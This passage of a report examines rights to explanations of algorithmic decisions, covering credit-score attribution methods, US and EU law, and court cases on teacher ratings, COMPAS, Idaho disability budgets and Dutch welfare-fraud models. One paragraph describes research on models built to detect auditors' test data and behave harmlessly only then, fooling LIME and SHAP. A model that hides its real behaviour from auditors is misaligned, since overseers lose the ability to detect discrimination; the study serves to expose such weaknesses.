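The invented formula is simple because it adds points for each factor separately. In a learned model, the effect of one input often depends on another. Suppose the formula also gives 30 points to anyone who has either a permanent job or a guarantor, with nothing extra for having both. The applicant has neither, so she still has 80 points. An otherwise identical person with both has 110.

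A popular family of attribution methods divides such a gap using Shapley values, which come from game theory. These methods add the missing factors one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one contributes. Here, whichever of the job and the guarantor is added first contributes 30 points and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 15. The applicant would learn that she lost 15 points for having no permanent job and 15 for having no guarantor.

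She could easily infer that finding a guarantor would raise her score to 95, which is still too low, when it would actually raise it to 110. The method applied its rule correctly, but she might give up even though finding a guarantor would have been enough.

Counterfactual explanations are easier to check, however complex the model is. If the company reruns the model with the changed input and the result changes, the explanation is true of that model. But the company cannot easily show that it has found the most useful counterfactual. With dozens of inputs, there may be thousands of combinations that lead to acceptance, and one search method may minimize the size of the change while another minimizes the number of inputs changed.

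Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied several popular attribution methods to the same predictions and found that the methods often differed on which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no agreed way to decide between the methods and often relied on personal preference. A company may therefore be able to choose the reasons a customer sees by choosing the method. As the two comparison groups above show, a disagreement does not prove that either method is wrong.

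Attribution methods can also misrepresent how a model reaches its decisions. LIME and SHAP, two of the best known, test a model by feeding it many artificial variations of a person's data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule when the data looked artificial. The explanations then often named the harmless factor as the important one. An authority should therefore not treat an attribution as proof that a model is fair. These models were built to deceive, so the study doesn't show how often honest companies give wrong explanations.

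CK's case shows that an explanation can be wrong without any of this technology. The explanation "equal weighting" was easy to understand, but it came with a score that contradicted the refusal. Testing explanations against the model, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend, would catch many errors of both kinds. A company that tells a customer she would have passed with €40,000 should have to run that case through the model that refused her and keep a record of the result.

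Buijsman points out that such explanations don't help people predict a model's next output. This matters less for a refused customer than for a doctor who uses the model every day. The customer needs to know whether her data are right and what would have changed her own result, but she doesn't need to predict the model's decisions about other people.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

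In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. This duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so in this respect it is broader than the right in CK's case, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

But the reasons can be much less detailed. A lender need only name the main factors, so the applicant in the example might read only "length of residence" and "income". She would not learn that she needed 100 points or that €40,000 would have been enough. The official commentary on Regulation B also allows lenders to pick the main reasons by comparing an applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. In the example, the first comparison ranks address highest and the second ranks income highest, and a lender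 could lawfully use either.

The federal regulator, the CFPB, addressed refusal notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the circular, as quoted in Visbanking's *CFPB*, lenders who use such algorithms must still disclose "the specific, principal reasons" for a refusal, even if they do not fully understand their own models. The CJEU later took a similar position, that complexity is no excuse. In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders against ticking a reason on a sample form if it did not accurately describe why they had refused the applicant.

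The regulator withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew together. In the official notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the regulator called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

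The withdrawal did not end the duty to give reasons, because the circulars explained how the regulator understood the existing law, and that law did not change. A lender that used an opaque model could now argue that the regulator no longer holds the view it published in 2022. But the law requires specific reasons from every lender, so the lender would still have to find an exception for complex models, and the regulator's position in the circular was that none exists. In practice, the withdrawal probably affects enforcement, since lenders have less reason to expect the regulator to pursue vague notices.

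The regulator also rewrote parts of Regulation B in 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, lists three major changes that took effect on 21 July. None concerns refusal notices, but one affects what applicants can do with them. The regulator now holds that the Act does not cover disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. If recent immigrants of one nationality were repeatedly refused because of "length of residence", they would still learn the reason, but the federal regulator would no longer regard the pattern as a violation of the Act unless the lender intended to discriminate.

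### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second European right to an explanation. The text appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. A person can use it if three conditions hold:

- A deployer, meaning a company or public body that uses an AI system, has made a decision about the person on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers uses such as recruitment, education and, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, assessing creditworthiness.
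- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it.

Unlike the GDPR right, the right in Article 86 does not require the decision to rest solely on automated processing. It can also cover a bank clerk's decision to refuse a loan on the basis of a score. Otherwise, a company could avoid explaining its decisions by having an employee approve each one. Under its third paragraph, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would continue to rely mainly on the GDPR.

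Article 86 may also be a poor fit for cases like hers. It covers decisions by the deployer, but Dun & Bradstreet ran the scoring system and the phone operator refused the contract. A court might treat the operator as a deployer because it used the score, or treat the score itself as a decision, as the CJEU did in the SCHUFA case. A points formula written by hand, like the invented one above, may not count as an AI system, but the GDPR still applies to it.

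The exception for point 2 of Annex III covers critical infrastructure, such as AI safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Most of these systems control equipment, so few people would have a decision about them to ask about. But if such a system cut off one district's electricity to protect the rest of the network, a resident who depended on medical equipment at home could not use Article 86 to find out why.

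It is harder to say when the right begins. Formally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems. For the systems in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended starting dates and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that duties the amendment did not address keep their original dates.

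It is less clear whether anybody can use this right yet. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Arguably, no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 would cover nothing before December 2027. The opposing argument is that Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by reference to Annex III, which is already published. Supporters of this view could add that lawmakers postponed the other rules mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that a bank can tell a customer what part a score played in its decision without either.

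The argument for waiting is probably stronger. The classification rules also exempt some Annex III systems that pose little risk, and without those rules a deployer cannot tell whether its system is exempt. The deployer may also lack the facts it needs to explain a decision. According to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, deployers are supposed to base their explanations on the instructions that the system's maker provides under Article 13, and Article 13 is in one of the postponed sections. A refused applicant loses little by citing Article 86 now, but should not depend on it.

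Some people may still not have the right to an explanation after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before then only if the design later changes significantly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that if one unit of a given type and model qualifies, later units can be sold without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. Because the provision refers to the whole Act and deployers count as operators, a literal reading would let a bank with an unchanged 2026 scoring model refuse a loan in 2029 without owing the applicant an explanation under Article 86. Much would depend on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

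### Proposed changes to the GDPR

These uncertainties make the GDPR right more important, and the EU is considering changes to the GDPR too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the conditions under which companies may use solely automated decisions, in place of a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also have made clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. Without that clarification, a customer in a case like CK's could argue that automating the decision is never necessary, because an employee can always decide on a phone contract.

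SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for clarification of the proposed changes to the rules on automated decisions. By March 2026, a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

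The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Summaries in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) mention no change to Article 22, which is consistent with EDRi's account but does not prove that the final position left the article unchanged. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and the existing article applies until a new law takes effect.

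Another part of the package could affect explanations more directly. CK's right is a form of the right of access, and the member states want to let companies treat a request as excessive if they can demonstrate "an abusive intention". Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A customer who asks once why a company refused her would not fit that example. But she may want the answer for a contract dispute rather than to protect her privacy, and the data protection authorities have warned that such a purpose should not automatically count as abuse. The final law should say so explicitly, because the CJEU held that the explanation's main purpose is to help people contest the decision.

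## Teacher scores in Houston

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers partly with a statistical model owned by the software company SAS, and even the district could not see the formula. In CK's case, the Austrian court could at least appoint an expert to say what she should see. But unlike a phone company's customer, the teachers were protected by the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids states and their school districts to take away someone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". A job can count as property while a contract protects it.

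### How the district scored its teachers

SAS's model, known as EVAAS, is a value-added model, which means that it tries to estimate how much a teacher adds to students' learning. The fullest account of how Houston used it is in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). In outline, SAS compared the average growth in test scores among a teacher's students with the average across Texas for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate might be off by chance. The result determined the teacher's rating:

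| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Suppose a teacher's students improve by 3 points less than the state average, with a standard error of 2. Her index is −3 / 2 = −1.5, or "below". If she had taught four times as many students with the same average result, the standard error would be about half as large. Her index would then be about −3, or "well below", although her students had done no worse. The index therefore reflects both how far below average a teacher's result is and how precisely it is estimated.

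Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. In 2012 the district made low value-added growth a reason for not renewing a contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective based on their EVAAS scores. It removed only 20% to 25% of them in each of three school years, well short of that goal. The district said that nobody lost a job solely because of a score, but it had told four teachers by letter that the ground for their dismissal was poor student progress or low value-added growth.

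SAS treated its software and the details of its method as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. A teacher received a general description of the method, a list of the students linked to her and the share of their teaching attributed to her in the model. The district admitted that no teacher could reproduce her score from this. The teachers' expert could not do so either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. The district did not check SAS's scores or pay anyone else to check them.

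### Why one claim survived and the other failed

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. They claimed that the dismissal procedure was unfair because nobody could check the scores, and that the scores measured teaching so poorly that using them was irrational. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith let the first claim go ahead and threw out the second.

Smith treated the two differently because he distinguished between two meanings of an accurate score. A score is correctly calculated if SAS used the right test results and its software worked as intended, but a correctly calculated score may still not measure good teaching.

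The procedural claim concerned only the calculation of the scores. Earlier rulings that bound Smith required that a public school teacher facing dismissal be told the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them. The district accepted that mistakes could occur, but teachers had no way to find the data-entry errors or faults in the code that might cause them.

Smith relied on a 1982 case, *Banks*, in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. By the time they appealed, the samples no longer existed and could not be retested, so an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith held that teachers likewise needed a chance to test their scores for themselves. He thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are a settled technique, while experts still disagree about value-added models.

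The district replied that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to SAS's trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said the trade secrets did not justify violating employees' rights. The proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". European law, by contrast, lets a court or data protection authority see the secret and decide how much to disclose.

The claim of irrationality was much harder to win, because a government policy passes if its connection to a legitimate aim is even debatably rational. The teachers argued that EVAAS was biased against teachers of certain types of class, that its scores were volatile, and that the scores disagreed with other measures of good teaching. But one of their own experts had agreed that there was "pretty good evidence" of a correlation between the scores and teachers' effects on test results. Smith concluded that even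 if every criticism was right, the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". He quoted a Tennessee case's example of a policy that would fail, which was rating Tennessee teachers by the test scores of students in Arizona.

The two halves of the ruling are consistent. A weak correlation across thousands of teachers can make scores somewhat useful to a district, but it doesn't help a teacher whose own score is wrong because of a typing error. She needs a way to find the error, which better average accuracy would not give her.

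### How correcting one score could change others

The district told teachers who found a mistake that it would not recalculate an individual score, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, at the district's expense, and this could change every other teacher's report. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". If each score depends on the others, a teacher needs everyone's data to check her own score.

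For example, if three teachers' students improve by an average of 10, 12 and 14 points, the overall average is 12 and the teachers score −2, 0 and +2 relative to that average. If the 14 is then corrected to 8, the average falls to 10 and the scores become 0, +2 and −2. The first two teachers each gain 2 points although nothing about their own classes has changed.

A single correction would usually have a tiny effect. Among 1,000 teachers, the same mistake would move the average by only 0.006 points. But a tiny change could matter to a teacher near a boundary, since an index of −1.99 was rated "below" and one of −2.01 "well below". Systematic errors are more serious. If the district had linked many students to the wrong teachers, many scores could be wrong, and a teacher who saw only her own class list might find nothing wrong with it. An outside auditor with all the data could look for such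 errors without publishing SAS's code. That would have been a great improvement, but it might not have satisfied Smith, who said that teachers must be able to test the scores on their own behalf.

### The settlement

Smith only refused to dismiss the claim before trial; he did not find that any particular score was wrong. The two sides settled that October, before any trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a staff panel to advise on appraisals. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees. The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

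The settlement bound only Houston, and other courts do not have to follow a trial court's opinion. The Texas Education Agency told districts in its *Update on Teacher Evaluations in Texas* that they could still use value-added measures. The case did not stop even Houston from using them, as long as the district did not dismiss people over scores they had no way to check.

### A secret risk score at sentencing

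A year before the Houston ruling, Wisconsin's highest court had accepted a secret score in a criminal case. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned this among his reasons for refusing probation and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

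COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, would not disclose how the program weighed each factor. Loomis argued that this denied him his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the inputs, because the report listed 21 questions and answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times. He had seen the same report as the judge and could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The judge had also said after sentencing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

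The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must carry written cautions:

- Northpointe has kept the weighting of factors secret.
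- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- Northpointe developed it to help corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect defendants' due process rights. The court's weakest argument was that checking the inputs was enough. Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests, but he could not check how much they raised his score or whether the program had calculated it correctly. The Houston teachers also had some of their inputs, and Smith held that this was not enough.

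The cautions are a poor substitute for a check, because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable doesn't learn whether it is too high or too low, or by how much. Warnings about accuracy may also have only a small effect on how much people rely on a model, as in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who supported the result in Loomis's case, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS" had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

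Requiring independent reasons also creates a dilemma, because the score adds nothing if the other reasons fully justify the sentence, and if it does affect the sentence, the defendant serves time partly because of something he cannot check. The court answered that scores can help judges set the terms of supervision or divert low-risk offenders from prison. These uses are more suitable, but diversion is hard to separate from the forbidden use of scores to decide whether to imprison someone. A defendant with a mistakenly high score could go to prison when an accurate one would have kept him out.

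It isn't clear that secrecy made COMPAS much more accurate. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model simple enough for a defendant to check by hand predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. The model used only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests.

Smith cited Loomis's case in his Houston opinion, describing the score there as a "non-determinative factor". The cases do differ in this respect, because Houston had made a low score a reason for dismissal in itself. But the distinction depends on how much weight the score received, and a judge's account of that is weak evidence once the defendant has challenged the sentence. The distinction also leaves a person facing prison with less opportunity to check a score than a teacher facing dismissal.

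### Disability budgets in Idaho

*K.W. v. Armstrong* shows how hard it can be to replace a bad formula after a court has ruled against it. Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare sets a yearly budget for each of roughly 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who receive care at home or in the community instead of in an institution. It pays for this care through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. Participants sued after the department cut some of these budgets in 2011.

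The calculation was simple. For one woman, K.C., the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before further adjustments. But she could not have learned from this calculation that the amounts in it came from bad data. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) reports that the department began with 3,512 records and could use only 733, or about 21%. The department's staff estimated that the tool gave 10–15% of participants too little, but the department had never checked how many budgets were actually insufficient.

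Before the department abolished a system of human review, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with inadequate budgets were probably more likely to ask for a review, so 62% was not the error rate for all budgets, but it was a strong reason to keep the reviews.

Participants also had trouble appealing. Assessors scored their abilities with a copyrighted booklet, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let participants look at the questions and answers but not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and about a third of participants did not qualify for a review in which the department could pay someone to help them.

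Judge Lynn Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process. He thus went further than Smith did in Houston, where poor accuracy alone was not enough. The evidence was also more damning, because the department's own staff had described the faults. Winmill gave the department 90 days to submit plans to:

- let participants see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in appeals
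- make sure that each participant had a suitable person to help with an appeal
- define the "health and safety" standard for getting a larger budget
- improve the tool and test it regularly.

Regular testing is a better remedy than disclosure alone. It can catch errors that no individual would spot, and a participant who cannot read the notice gains little from a copy of the formula.

Under a settlement that Winmill approved in January 2017, the department agreed to replace the tool, but doing so has proved difficult. Winmill later set a deadline of June 2022. The department chose a new assessment, but its publisher would not let participants see the user's manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represent the participants, a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic". The publisher then refused to work with Idaho,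 and the department had to start again.

On 31 March 2025, Winmill held the department in civil contempt in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025). He accepted that it had made serious efforts, but it had delayed the new system instead of asking him for more time. He ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. A special master the court appointed in 2024 is helping the two sides choose another tool. In January 2026 the department was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

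The most useful part of the settlement may therefore be the rule that, until a new tool is ready, participants can have their budget from the earlier system if it is higher. Without this protection, they would have had lower budgets during almost a decade of delay. Any public body that replaces a defective score should offer something similar.

### Rulings in 2026

Florida lost a related case on 6 January 2026. In *Chianne D. v. Harris* (2026), Judge Marcia Morales Howard of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found that the notices Florida sent to families when it ended their Medicaid coverage because their income was too high were often "so vague and general as to provide no reason at all", as quoted in the Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026). New notices must state the household size and income that the state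 used. Florida had to stop ending coverage for this reason until its notices were adequate, and to send new ones to people who had lost coverage since 31 March 2023 and not regained it, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026).

These two figures are useful because the income limits are public. A mother of three who reads that the state counted only two children can see the mistake and work out whether she qualifies. Loomis also had his inputs, but he could not work out his risk score without the formula.

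A federal appeals court ruling of 21 May 2026, *Bellin v. McDonald*, concerns who can bring such a case. Rosalind Bellin, who was 80 and seriously ill, asked New York's Medicaid programme for 24-hour care at home. It offered her eight hours a day, and she could not appeal until she had enrolled and asked for more. ElderLawAnswers' *Court Recognizes Property Interest in 24-Hour Care Services* reports that the court recognised a property interest in the care. The case did not involve a score, but people whose care hours depend on a formula could use the ruling to argue that due process protects them. Others may still have no property interest. A Houston teacher on a fixed-term contract had one only until the term ended. If the district had let her contract expire because of a secret score, she might have had no constitutional right to check the score.

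## Welfare fraud scores in the Netherlands

Idaho's formula set the size of a person's benefits, while two Dutch systems picked out people to investigate for fraud or errors. Investigators in Amsterdam, for example, can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, though being flagged does not in itself reduce or end anyone's benefits. The national government kept the workings of its system, SyRI, secret even from the court that struck down the system's legal basis in 2020. Amsterdam built a readable model called Smart Check and shared it with journalists, then abandoned it in 2023.

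### How SyRI selected people

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (risk indication system), linked government records to find people who might be breaking the rules on benefits, taxes or work. Under a law in force since 2014, two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, could ask the social affairs minister to use it in a particular project. The Hague District Court's judgment on SyRI (2020) lists 17 categories of data these bodies could supply, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

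The process had four steps:

1. A foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
2. Its software compared the coded records with a risk model, which gave points for each of a set of indicators. A person, company or address whose score reached a cut-off became a potential hit.
3. The agency decoded the potential hits and sent them to the minister, whose inspectorate decided which ones deserved investigation.
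4. The minister sent risk reports on those cases to the bodies taking part, and to the police or prosecutors if they asked.

The government published only a few examples of indicators. One was a bank balance that had grown exponentially within a year. Another was a person who had several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and had registered multiple vehicles in a short time.

A risk report could stay on file for two years without the person knowing. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette, but it did not have to tell residents that it had processed their data or had a report on them. They could find out by asking to see the register of reports, but few would have had any reason to ask.

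### What the court could not find out

Civil society groups sued the state in 2018, saying SyRI was a dragnet that used data mining and deep learning. The state replied that it used a simple decision tree to compare existing facts. The court could not tell who was right because the state would not disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

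The secrecy and the state's thin explanations left other questions open too. The court could not assess:

- whether the inspectorate had properly validated the model and its indicators
- whether the safeguards against discrimination were adequate, although the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts" and the model might have linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background
- whether the inspectorate kept its analysts sufficiently separate from its investigators.

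The state disclosed little about the scoring, but it did say that rarer indicators earned more points. This raises a doubt, because a rare circumstance isn't necessarily suspicious. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 households, or 3%, commit fraud. If 100 households have three garages and 3 of them commit fraud, having three garages doesn't change the chance of fraud. If 2,000 households have conflicting address records and 200 of them commit fraud, the conflict is a useful sign, because it raises the chance from 3% to 10%. Scoring by rarity alone would give more points for the garages. The state said that rarity was only one factor, so the real model may have avoided this mistake, but nobody outside the government could check.

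### Why the court struck down the law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government may interfere with it only when necessary for certain aims, such as the country's economic wellbeing, and when the law fairly balances the aim against the intrusion. The court agreed with the state that benefit fraud was a serious problem and that the government should use new technology against it. It also rejected the claimants' argument that the state had to prove SyRI effective in advance.

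The law failed on the question of balance because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report if they could not know what had led to it. People without a report also could not check that the government had been right to process their data. Each public body decided for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the full combination of data before a project began.

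The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR. It was enough that a report significantly affected a person's private life, even though officials could not impose a penalty based on the report alone.

Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had supported the claimants. In Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), he called the judgment a strong precedent for other courts. But the court did not find that SyRI was inaccurate or that it discriminated, and it refused to order the state to disclose the model. It objected to the lack of insight into the model, "or at least" of other legal safeguards to compensate. The court might therefore have accepted a secret model if someone independent had checked it.

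The state's worry about evasion has some force, since a person who knows that owning three garages attracts attention can register one in a relative's name. This is a reason to hide the indicators from the public, but a weak one for hiding them from judges. The state could also have published how many risk reports led to confirmed fraud, and how the results compared across groups, without revealing the indicators.

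### Amsterdam's case for Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated it together, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives their account. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data, so the city ran the journalists' tests on that data itself.

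When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker reviews the application and can send it to investigators if it looks suspicious. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, but they can delay payments that people badly need. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It estimated that its scoring model, Smart Check, would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

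Officials also hoped to avoid the mistakes of earlier Dutch systems. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, many of them from migrant families. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam suspended its welfare model after Lighthouse Reports found it biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers.

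### How the model worked

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of learned model that people can read. It learns from past cases how much each input should raise or lower the score, then adds up these effects. An official can therefore see how much an applicant's number of addresses contributed to the score, much as in the invented credit score with points for income and length of residence.

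The model had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national public database, states that one employee checked each flag, a second carried out any investigation and a third decided on the application.

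The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and admitted that the investigators' judgments were partly subjective. If investigators had judged some groups more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. Investigators had also found more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A model trained on such cases is likely to flag too many ordinary applicants unless its developers correct for the difference.

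### Testing for bias

Whether the first version was biased depended on how the city measured bias. These figures from Lighthouse Reports compare applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False alarm rate (wrong flags as a share of sound applications) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
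| False alarm ratio (wrong flags as a share of all flags) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the false alarm ratio, which was worse for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. When this share differs between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot produce equal results for them on all of these measures.

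Suppose a model catches 80% of the faulty applications and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones in every group. In a group of 100 people with 60 faulty applications, it flags 48 correctly and 8 wrongly, so 14% of its flags are wrong. In a group of 100 with 40 faulty applications, it flags 32 correctly and 12 wrongly, so 27% are wrong. No mathematical adjustment can remove this conflict. The figures also cannot show whether the non-Dutch applications really had more problems or officials had simply judged them more harshly.

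Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice was defensible, but it made the gap between groups look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged when all applicants were counted, and about 70% more likely when only people with sound applications were counted.

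In 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city then changed how much each training case counted. Among applications worth investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. Among sound applications, it did the opposite. The model then wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the adjustment widened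 that gap.

### The objections of welfare recipients' representatives

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. Staff presented the model in late 2021 and answered questions about its data and its bias tests. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, lists the council's main objections:

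- The model at that stage used year of birth, and the council thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and some other inputs but went ahead with the pilot. City council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

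The 3% figure is a good reason to expect many false alarms, but caseworkers screening the same applications face the same problem. The figure is therefore a stronger argument against investigating so many people than against using a model to choose them. The council did not defend the existing process either. One of its members, Anke van der Vliet, said they had always considered it discriminatory.

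Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the adjusted model could treat migrants fairly overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Such biases are hard to detect because combining characteristics quickly makes the groups very small. Eight yes-or-no characteristics give 256 combinations, so 1,600 applications would average only about six per combination.

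A clearer explanation of the model would not have answered these objections. The Participation Council could object to the use of year of birth because the city had told it what the inputs were. Letting people contest the result may not win them over either. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased trust in AI welfare decisions and did not overcome the basic opposition of the people affected.

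### The pilot and the decision to stop

Between April and August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had largely reversed since the first tests. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The journalists found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag people with children, a bias the city had not tested for.

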